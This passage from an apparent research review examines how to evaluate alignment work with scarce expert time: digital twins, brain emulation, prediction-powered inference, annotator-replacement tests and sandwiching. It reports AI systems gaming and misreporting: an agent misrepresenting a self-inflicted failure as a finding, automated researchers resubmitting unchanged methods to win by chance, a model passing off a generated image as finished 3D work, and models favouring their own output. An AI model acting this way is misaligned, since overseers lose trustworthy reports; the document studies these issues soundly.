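Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general would answer. The correlation of only 0.20 means the twins captured little of how one person differs from another. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were too similar to one another, followed stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and behaved more rationally than people do.

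The twins' average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from asking only about ten people, although a typical study used about 700 twins. Adding more twins would not have helped, because they shared the remaining error.

Better models and richer records improve the results. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,052 Americans and had an AI interview each of them for about two hours. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate the participants. On questions from a large social survey, the imitations matched the person's exact answer 72.8% of the time when the prompt included both the interview and the person's other survey answers, and 60.4% of the time when it included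 only demographics. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time.

The imitations therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between a guess based on demographics and the person's own consistency. When the model had no survey answers, removing 80% of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the imitations' answers varied less than people's did, and the extra information did not help predict how people would act in economic games played for real money.

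These results are encouraging for attitudes that a person has more or less stated already. Judging a proof or a research plan is different, because the answer depends on skill as well as opinion. A twin can learn from a mathematician's past reports that she dislikes long case analyses, but whether it finds the gap in a new proof depends on the underlying model's ability.

*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes the closest test with a specialist, though it is an old one. The test used a version of GPT-3 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett saw his real answer to a question alongside four from the model and picked the right one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The model could often write a convincing answer in his style, but the test did not measure whether it would accept the same arguments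 as he would.

A team that wants a twin of an expert should therefore have the expert label some new items twice, a few weeks apart, and check how close the twin comes to the expert's own consistency. It should also run the same model with no information about the expert. If the plain model matches the expert's labels as well as the twin does, the twin is only another copy of the model. A team with twins of several experts can also usefully check whether the twins' errors are more correlated than the experts' errors.

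### Emulating researchers' brains

Some people in AI safety have proposed copying the researcher more literally, through whole brain emulation, which would be a computer simulation detailed enough to think as the original person does. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If it became possible, one alignment researcher could be copied thousands of times, and each copy could run faster than a biological brain.

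Supporters present this as an alternative to slowing AI down or making human researchers more productive. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a discussion among the researcher davidad, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host, the host suggests that an emulation might be easier to trust than a language model because it would come from a human mind. Sandberg adds that people roughly understand how human minds work and can recognise when one has gone badly wrong.

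Emulating a human brain would be very hard in practice. Davidad estimated that scanning one brain in ten years would take about 600,000 light microscopes and cost $120 billion. X-ray scanning might cost only $3 billion, but it would have difficulty distinguishing the many kinds of protein in nerve cell membranes. Davidad thought there was about a 70% chance that these proteins would be a blocker. Researchers had spent more than ten years trying to emulate a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, without finishing. A first human emulation might be unable to form new memories, which would make it a poor researcher and perhaps a poor judge of anything that takes an hour to read.

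*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) suggests a way to imitate a person without a complete brain scan. A model would learn to predict the person's actions with the help of brain recordings. These would become more and more out of date during training, so the model would have to do more of the person's thinking itself. The essay expresses hope that researchers imitated this way could speed up alignment research a hundredfold, but it also raises several objections. The imitation could drift from the original over time. It may predict the person well but work quite differently inside, and so behave differently in new situations. It would also probably need far more computing power than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so developers might not wait for it.

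Emulation would remove the shortage of expert hours, but a thousand emulations of one researcher would all share that researcher's training, tastes and misconceptions. If the researcher made errors like those in the example above, the average of a thousand scores would still be off by about 6 points. Emulating ten researchers would reduce the error further, but only to the extent that their mistakes differed.

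The copies could be more useful if they did more than vote. One could search the literature for earlier attempts while another reran the analysis, and both could report back before anyone gave a score. This would help with mistakes caused by haste or missing information, and a team can already try it with copies of a language model.

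## Correcting machine labels with a small expert sample

Adding copies of a machine judge does not remove the errors they all share. But if experts label some of the same items, a team can measure the judge's average error and subtract it from the result. This corrects an overall figure, such as the share of a model's answers that experts would accept, but does not show which individual labels are wrong.

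### Why counting machine labels gives the wrong total

Suppose experts would accept 70% of a model's answers, and a machine judge agrees with them on 85% of the answers they would accept and 85% of those they would reject. The judge rightly accepts 0.85 × 70% = 59.5% of all answers and wrongly accepts 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%, so the model's measured success rate is 64%. Judging more answers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the 6-point error.

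The size of the bias depends on the model being graded. With the same judge, a model that succeeds 90% of the time would score 78%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time would score 50%. These scores rank the two models correctly, but a judge's scores don't always do so. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge that grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own. If every model under test is right wherever the judge is right, the ranking is exactly reversed. The models then disagree with the judge only where they are right and it is wrong, so better models disagree with it more often and score lower.

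A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models incorrectly. With 85% agreement, its score can be up to 15 points too high for one model and 15 points too low for another. Two models would have to differ by more than 30 points to guarantee a correct ranking, but leading models often differ by only one or two. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations still either treat the judge's labels as true or apply informal fixes, such as combining the results of several prompts.

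### Adding back the average difference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that works with any judge, however bad. To estimate a success rate, count each accepted answer as 1 and each rejected answer as 0, then proceed as follows:

1. The judge labels a large number of items, N. Take the average.
2. Experts label a small random sample of n items, and the judge labels those too.
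3. For each item in the sample, subtract the judge's label from the expert's. Take the average of these differences.
4. Add it to the average from step 1.

estimate = average judge label (N items) + average of (expert − judge) (n items)

If the judge accepts 64% of 10,000 answers, and on a sample of 200 the experts accept 71% and the judge 66%, the estimated expert acceptance rate for all 10,000 is 64% + (71% − 66%) = 69%. Survey statisticians have long used this method, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

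The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(expert − judge) / n

Machine labels are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first part negligible. The second part depends on how much the differences vary from item to item, not on the size of the bias. If a judge scored every essay exactly five points too low, a single expert score would be enough to correct them all.

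With expert labels alone, the variance would be Var(expert) / n. The correction therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the expert labels do, and a poor judge can make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge's labels a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × average judge label (N items) + average of (expert − λ × judge) (n items)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best weight with unlimited machine labels is the covariance between expert and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. The variance is then:

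variance = Var(expert) × (1 − ρ²) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the expert's labels and the judge's. With the best weight, a team can reduce the number of expert labels by a fraction ρ² and keep the same precision.

### A worked example

Suppose again that the true success rate is 70% and that the judge is right 85% of the time, but that it now makes equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections:

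| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert accepts | 62.5% | 7.5% | 70% |
| Expert rejects | 7.5% | 22.5% | 30% |

The judge's total happens to be correct, but the team cannot know that without asking experts. Both sets of labels have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Their covariance is 0.625 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.135, so their correlation ρ is 0.135 / 0.21 ≈ 0.64 and ρ² is about 0.41. The best-weighted version therefore needs about 41% fewer expert labels. The unweighted version needs 29% fewer, because the differences between the two sets of labels have a variance of 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the expert labels.

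With 200 expert labels and no judge, the 95% margin of error would be about 6.4 points. The team could get the same margin from 120 expert labels and 5,000 further machine labels. If expert labels cost $300 each, as in the invented security project, and machine labels cost ten cents each, the total would be about $36,500 instead of $60,000.

The saving shrinks quickly as the model under test improves. For the same judge, still right 85% of the time with balanced errors, the change in expert labels needed is:

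| True success rate | Unweighted | Best weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% fewer | 49% fewer |
| 70% | 29% fewer | 41% fewer |
| 80% | 6% fewer | 28% fewer |
| 85% | 18% more | 17% fewer |
| 90% | 67% more | 3% fewer |

When the model succeeds 90% of the time, three quarters of the judge's rejections are mistakes, so a rejection is weak evidence that an expert would reject the answer.

### Why the sample must be random

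The correction assumes that the judge's average error on the sample is the same, apart from chance, as its average error on everything else. If experts label only the answers the judge is unsure about, they will probably find an unusually high error rate, which the team will then wrongly apply to the easy answers. The sample can also become unrepresentative by accident, for example if specialists skip the items they find hardest. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that when the chance of getting a label depends on what the label would have been, every method they tested gives a biased estimate, including using the expert labels alone.

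A team can still send contested items to its experts more often than other items if it fixes each item's chance of selection in advance and gives every item some chance. The team then weights each expert label in inverse proportion to that chance, so a label on an item with a 10% chance of selection counts five times as much as a label on one with a 50% chance.

The team also needs separate expert labels for improving the judge and for correcting it. Song and colleagues call using the same labels for both "double-dipping". A judge tuned on 200 expert labels will agree with those labels unusually well, so its errors will look smaller than they are. In their test on housing data, double-dipping made the confidence intervals too narrow, so the intervals missed the true value more often than they should have. The same would probably happen if a team tried 20 prompts for its judge, kept the one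 that best matched the expert labels and then used those labels for the correction.

Each new model needs a new expert sample, because the judge's bias varies between models. A new sample is especially important if the team trains a model against the judge, since over-optimisation will produce more answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

### At most half the expert labels

Laboratories most need help with grading their newest model, which is often better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many machine labels the team collects. The result holds under these conditions:

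- The expert's label is a yes or a no, such as correct or incorrect.
- The judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds.
- The team picks the items for expert labelling at random.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels, with no further information about the items.

The argument runs roughly as follows, where b is the model's true success rate:

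1. Under these conditions, no unbiased estimate has a lower variance than the best-weighted one above. The number of expert labels therefore falls by at most a fraction ρ², and it remains to show that ρ² is no more than a half.
2. For each verdict the judge can give, let r be the chance that an expert would accept an answer with that verdict. The expert labels still vary around r, with a variance of r(1 − r). This is the part the judge cannot predict.
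3. Now imagine guessing the expert's label by saying "accept" with probability r. The guess is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), which is twice the unpredictable variance.
4. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so does this guess. Its error rate is therefore at least 1 − b, and the unpredictable variance is at least (1 − b)/2 on average.
5. The total variance of the expert labels is b(1 − b). The unpredictable share is therefore at least 1/(2b), which is never less than a half, so ρ² is at most a half.

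A judge comes close to the limit only if it and the model are both nearly perfect, and the judge catches every bad answer but wrongly rejects about as many good answers as there are bad ones. With balanced errors the saving is much smaller: 17% in the table above when the judge and the model are both right 85% of the time. If the model is right wherever the judge is, and the judge grades the model against its own yes-or-no answers, the saving is at most 11%.

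The limit is higher for better judges. If a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. In the example, when the model succeeds 70% of the time, the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, so the limit is a factor of four, but the actual reduction is only a factor of 1.7.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gains on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations judged by experts. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below two. Letting the judge give a probability raised the gain somewhat, but not above two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged. Those models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses, so a stronger judge helps only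 until the model under test catches up with it.

The most important exception to this limit is work that is much easier to check than to do. A judge may recognise a valid proof that it could never have found, and so agree with experts far more often than the model succeeds. This exception seems less likely to apply to fuzzy tasks such as judging research plans, because recognising a good plan is the hard part. The limit also doesn't cover tests on which the model succeeds less than half the time.

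Comparisons between two models need a separate calculation, because a model that wins half its comparisons against a strong rival isn't weak. If the expert and the judge each choose either side half the time and agree on a share *a* of the pairs, the correlation between their choices is 2*a* − 1 and the share of expert labels saved is (2*a* − 1)². A judge that agrees with the expert on 85% of pairs saves 49% of the expert labels, while one that agrees on 60%, the best result on *TASTE*, saves only 4%.

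### When a judge costs less than experts alone

Machine labels also cost something. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derived a condition for when a judge lowers the total bill. Their method uses expert labels to measure two rates: s, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and α, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the true success rate θ is:

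θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

Let c_H be the price of an expert label and c_L the price of a machine label. The judge makes the evaluation cheaper when:

(√A + √(D × c_L / c_H))² < θ(1 − θ)

A = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (s − α)²

D = q(1 − q) / (s − α)²

A reflects the uncertainty from measuring the judge's two rates with a limited number of expert labels, and D reflects the uncertainty from using a limited number of machine labels. The right-hand side, θ(1 − θ), is the variance of a single expert label. The precision the team wants cancels out, so it doesn't affect whether the judge pays off. If A alone is larger than θ(1 − θ), the judge doesn't pay off even if its labels are free.

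Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and model on each of two tests. Only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images, would need fewer human labels than having people check the model's answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 gets about 81% of these questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

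For the six pairs that passed, the judge was worth using once a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from 9 cents to about $22. Expert labels usually cost more than that, so the judge's value would usually depend on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones rather than on its price.

However, this condition is too strict as a test of whether to use a judge at all, because it applies to only one method. For the judge in the worked example, A is about 0.29 and θ(1 − θ) is 0.21. The team would need 38% more expert labels with this method than without the judge, but 41% fewer with best-weighted prediction-powered inference. This is because Choi and colleagues use the expert labels only to measure the judge's error rates, while prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence of how often the model succeeds. On the other hand, Choi and colleagues'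 calculation leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure α. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, experts must check about 500 answers to find 50 wrong ones.

Even without a judge, a team can use fewer labels by grouping answers by the model's stated confidence and sampling from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, this method estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro with a typical error of 2.46 points. Simple random sampling would give an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping saves roughly a fifth of the labels, even though the models' confidence was often badly calibrated. Taking the same number of answers from every group gave a much larger error, 4.56 points, because few answers fell into the low-confidence groups.

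A team with very few expert labels may do better with a simple method. Choi and colleagues cite work showing that the weight in prediction-powered inference then becomes a substantial source of error, because the team has to estimate it from the same few labels.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Some teams want to stop collecting expert labels once they have shown that a machine judge is reliable. One test is to substitute the judge for each annotator in turn and see whether agreement within the group changes. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. They calculated it for the human group and for each group with one person replaced, and repeated this on many random resamples of the items.

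They then used an equivalence test, which assumes that the swap changes alpha by more than a set margin and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence against it. An ordinary test for a difference would be misleading, because with very few items it would find no significant difference for almost any model. The model passed the equivalence test on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on fact-checks of political statements (p = 0.155). The second result means there was not enough evidence that the model was close enough to people, which doesn't prove that it differs from them.

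Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that compares the model with each person directly:

1. At least three people label the same random items, usually 50 to 100.
2. Leave one person out. On each item, measure how well that person and the model each match the remaining people.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
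4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore replace an expert even if it does clearly worse, as long as the gap is well under 20 points. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used the test with three graduate students and an allowance of 0.15. On 74 questions, the judge and one of the students each did at least as well as the other 89.2% of the time, and the tie counted as a win for the judge.

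Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations. Of the ten datasets, its labels are the closest to those used in alignment training. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but had trouble with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A team should therefore test each kind of judgement separately. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might pass more often.

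Both tests can pass a useless model when experts barely agree. If three experts and a model all answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, replacing an expert with the model would leave alpha near zero, where it was before. The model would usually pass the alternative annotator test too. It would do at least as well as the person left out on 87.5% of the items, and the same would be true in reverse, which is easily enough to pass with 100 items and an allowance of 0.2. With two possible answers and this allowance, strong disagreement doesn't make the test harder to pass, although Calderon and colleagues expect it to. Passing would have meant very little in the first round of *TASTE*, where researchers agreed 53% of the time.

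### A judge validated on ten pairs

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare research reports written by an automated system and find out which method of generating ideas led to the best research. To check GPT-5.5's judgments, the team recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each expert compared one pair of reports under the same criteria as GPT-5.5, and five experts saw each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the same report as the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

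Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. This may be true, but ten pairs are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes 58%. A coin flip would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a related problem. It used 288 annotators with only ten pairs each, which was too little data per person for the alternative annotator test to be informative.

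The 10-point gap is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge could score about 68% just by always picking the report that most experts prefer. Two experts can disagree because either one has an unusual opinion, but this judge disagrees with an expert only when that expert's opinion is the unusual one. If each expert picks the more popular report 70% of the time, two experts agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, while the judge agrees with an individual expert on 70%.

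Such a judge would still save few labels if the team wanted to estimate how often experts prefer one method to another. By the formula for comparisons, 68% agreement reduces the number of expert labels needed by about 13%. Most of the variation between individual experts is unpredictable to any judge, so a judge can look as good as an expert in a replacement test and still contribute little to a corrected estimate.

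The check also covered only finished reports, but the team used the same model to compare short descriptions of ideas, which is a different task. Two authors co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools, so a larger check by an outside group would be valuable.

### Matching experts is not the same as being right

Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge in their test always predicts the majority vote or, for numerical scores, the average. They designed the test for cases without gold labels, where the group's opinion has to substitute for the truth. A model that repeats the experts' shared mistakes will therefore do better than one that corrects them.

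Prediction-powered inference also treats expert labels as correct, so it reproduces the experts' systematic errors. Suppose 30% of a model's code changes contain a security flaw, and experts notice only half of the flaws. They accept 85% of the changes, although only 70% are safe. A perfect machine judge would accept 70%, but the correction would raise the estimate to 85%. More expert labels would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. If the experts all missed the same flaws, the perfect judge would also do badly in a replacement test, because it would agree with them on 85% of the changes while they agreed with one another on all of them.

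The software developers described earlier, who called most pairs of safe and vulnerable code equally secure, show that this can happen with real annotators. When the experts and the judge differ, a team needs evidence from outside the group to find out which is right. For security, it can plant known flaws in some of the code and count how many each side finds. For research plans, it can run a few of the experiments on which the judge and the experts disagree, though each may take weeks.

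## What experiments can test when expert time is short

A team that plants a flaw in a piece of code has a gold label for it without asking an expert. Research on scalable oversight often similarly uses questions whose answers are already known. This saves expert time but restricts what the experiments can test.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to practise supervising superhuman models on models that already exist. It needs a task at which the model is more capable than most people but less capable than specialists. Cotra's example, as Bowman and colleagues retell it, is medical advice. A language model has read far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a lot of outdated and false material. The experiment asks whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice. In full, it runs as follows:

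1. Non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably. They may prompt it or retrain it, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have written.
2. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
3. Experts check the model's work and compare it with the work of a model trained under their own careful supervision.
4. The researchers improve the oversight method and start again.

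The goal is a method that works the first time without step 3, because nobody could carry out that step for a model that surpasses every expert. The design uses experts sparingly but needs them in every round.

Bowman and colleagues left the experts out of their own experiment. They used multiple-choice questions with published answers, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Some questions came from MMLU and the rest from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model, which had the whole text.

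The data company Surge AI supplied five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat model and then another 100 alone:

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
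| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The "experts" on QuALITY are people with no time limit, and the MMLU figure is the benchmark makers' guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

Participants did better than the model partly by cross-examining it. They asked it for separate facts before asking the question itself, or asked it whether each answer choice was true or false, restarting the conversation between choices. For the stories, they asked for quotations that they could then find in the text.

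They also became too confident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even when the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY. The participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to challenge them. Without an answer key, the researchers would have needed experts to discover this.

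Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which made the experiment easier than real oversight. This probably made little difference, because their accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. The results cover only four people per task, which is a bigger concern. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group because they scored well above the model on their own (84% and 89%).

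### Experts who have only read the story

Expertise is easy to get with QuALITY, because anyone can become an expert on a story by reading it for half an hour. The debate study by Khan and colleagues, described earlier, used this by hiding the stories from the judges. The human judges still needed a lot of time, but they did not have to be specialists, and the questions came with correct answers.

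Hiding a text from a judge imitates a supervisor's lack of information well, but their lack of skill poorly. A judge who has not seen a story can rely on a quotation that a program has marked as genuine, but knowing that a line of a proof is quoted accurately helps much less if the judge cannot follow the proof. Debate also helped Kenton and colleagues' judges less reliably when they could see the whole text. Success with hidden texts is therefore weak evidence that a method would help people judge research that is too difficult for them.

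Researchers can also write the answer first, then test whether a non-expert can lead a model to it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this for people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. Their system divides the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them, though the user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system updates the tree after each group of answers, then writes a requirements document.

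Zhou and colleagues used 37 test cases, each with a reference document, based on a real website, that represented what the user wanted. They scored each new document by the share of the reference document's requirements it met. With GPT-5 as the writer, the system scored 67%, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The gain was smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 57% to 62%.

The design includes an expert evaluator, but in the main experiment a language model did the evaluating. Another played the users, and a language model had also written the target documents. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated users against real ones, and human judges who scored some of the finished websites also favoured the new method. But the main result mostly shows that the system can extract requirements from a model that has a list of them. It doesn't show whether a professional would approve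 of the document.

### When the model overtakes the experts

Sandwiching fails when the model becomes better at the task than the available experts. Leading models have already caught up with people on GPQA, for example. Researchers can replace participants who are too good at the task, as two of Bowman and colleagues' were, but there may be no better experts to hire.

Suppose experts answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the model answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

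0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 14% of questions

A team that assumes the expert labels are correct would measure the model's accuracy as 86%, but about two thirds of the apparent model errors would be mistakes by the experts. The team would also give a lower score to an oversight method that taught non-experts to trust the model when the model was right and the experts were wrong.

The team could switch to an older, weaker model, but an oversight method that works on the older model may not work on the newer one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. The team would give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project and see how well it continues the work. They would judge the agent's work against the project's result, so no expert has to be better than the model. Such projects are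 useful only until a new model is trained on their results, and a published result can be wrong.

### How many labels a result needs

In *TASTE*, the best model agreed with 60% of the gold labels on 92 pairs of research proposals. If an experiment measures a share p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 60% on 92 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points in either direction, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50%, which is guessing, to 70%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take 1.96² × 0.24 / 0.03² ≈ 1,020 pairs. *TASTE* used about one hour of expert time per pair, so the larger set would take roughly 1,000 expert hours. Each of the ten researchers would have to spend more than 100 hours on it, compared with nine hours on the original ratings.

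The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but the 92 pairs in *TASTE* come from 50 proposals, so one odd score can affect several pairs. A team could get more pairs from the same ratings by using each proposal in more pairs, but the extra pairs would add less information than the formula implies.

Comparing two methods can take even more labels. Suppose two models judge the same pairs and give different answers on 40% of them. A team would need about 1,250 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. With 92 pairs, it could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, which is slightly larger than the gap in *TASTE* between the best model (60%) and the human researchers (77%). If a new training method closed half that gap, the team would probably not detect the improvement with 92 pairs.

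Rare failures also require large samples, because even if experts check n outputs and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one code change in 1,000 contains a planted backdoor, experts would have to review about 3,000 changes and find no backdoors, which would take 1,500 hours at half an hour each. If they notice only half of all backdoors, they would have to review twice as many changes.

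### New outputs need new grades

Researchers can reuse the labels in *TASTE* to test any new judge, because the proposals stay the same. But as Christiano noted, grades of a model's own outputs go out of date when the model changes.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, grades models on tasks from its own staff's work. In October 2026, it tested six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They still consider this a failure because Epoch would have rejected work of this quality from a person or sent it back for revision.

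The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the output of the models it was testing at so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic check that tested for finished code and a written conclusion could easily have passed this report. A reader would notice the mistake only by asking why so many answers were missing.

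Less than a month later, both leading models had successors, and Epoch published new results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November tests met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Grading by hand revealed a difference that did not show up in the cheaper benchmarks. But if the November round had about as many tasks as the October one, a different choice of tasks could have changed the gap considerably.

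Hong and colleagues say that these tasks take more work to evaluate than most standard benchmarks. Having models grade them would save that work, but in the November tests models ranked their own output above better work by people, so their grades would have favoured the models.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a more careful attempt to automate this kind of grading. The centre built a model judge that opens the AI's work and a human professional's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. It calibrated the judge on earlier models but concluded that human judges are still necessary. In one example that a quick inspection could misjudge, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom design. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to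 show was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge calibrated on earlier models may miss tricks that only newer models use.

### Automatic scores and the choice of problem

Wen and colleagues write that alignment has many more promising research directions than people to pursue them. AI agents could pursue some of the rest, but they need to find out quickly whether an idea has worked, which favours problems that a program can score.

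Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved:

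share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one benchmark. The program also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). These methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

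Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run. On all seven failures, the agents' best method surpassed the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw the scores, while the researchers could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them.

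The agents could not have worked this way with expert labels. They produced 1,601 methods. If experts had graded just 100 outputs from each method and spent ten minutes on each output, as researchers did on each proposal in *TASTE*, the grading would have taken about 26,700 hours and cost $4 million at $150 an hour.

A method could also have scored well by luck more easily on a small test set graded by experts. If 20 methods all have a true success rate of 60% and a team tests each on 92 independent items, the highest score will be nearly 70% on average. Even with automatic benchmarks, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

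Reducing the ten failures is useful, but Chen and colleagues chose them partly because benchmarks could measure them. They warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. If laboratories give most of their agents' time to problems with automatic scores, they may make rapid progress on those and little on the rest. Reports of that progress could also make alignment as a whole look closer to solved than it is.

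### Judgements on which experts differ

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining problems include some of the most important ones. These are fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree.

One such task is judging how much a test result reveals about a model's behaviour elsewhere. Giving a powerful model a real chance to do harm would be too dangerous, so researchers measure something else, such as its honesty in an artificial test. Chen and colleagues point out that a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether each method in their study works. But people still had to choose the benchmarks and must decide how much a better score means.

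Another is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of scheming start out even and each paper alone would halve them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls from 50% to 0.1%. If they all depend on the same unproven assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at about 33%. Treating the papers as independent could therefore make the final estimate badly wrong even if every paper is sound.

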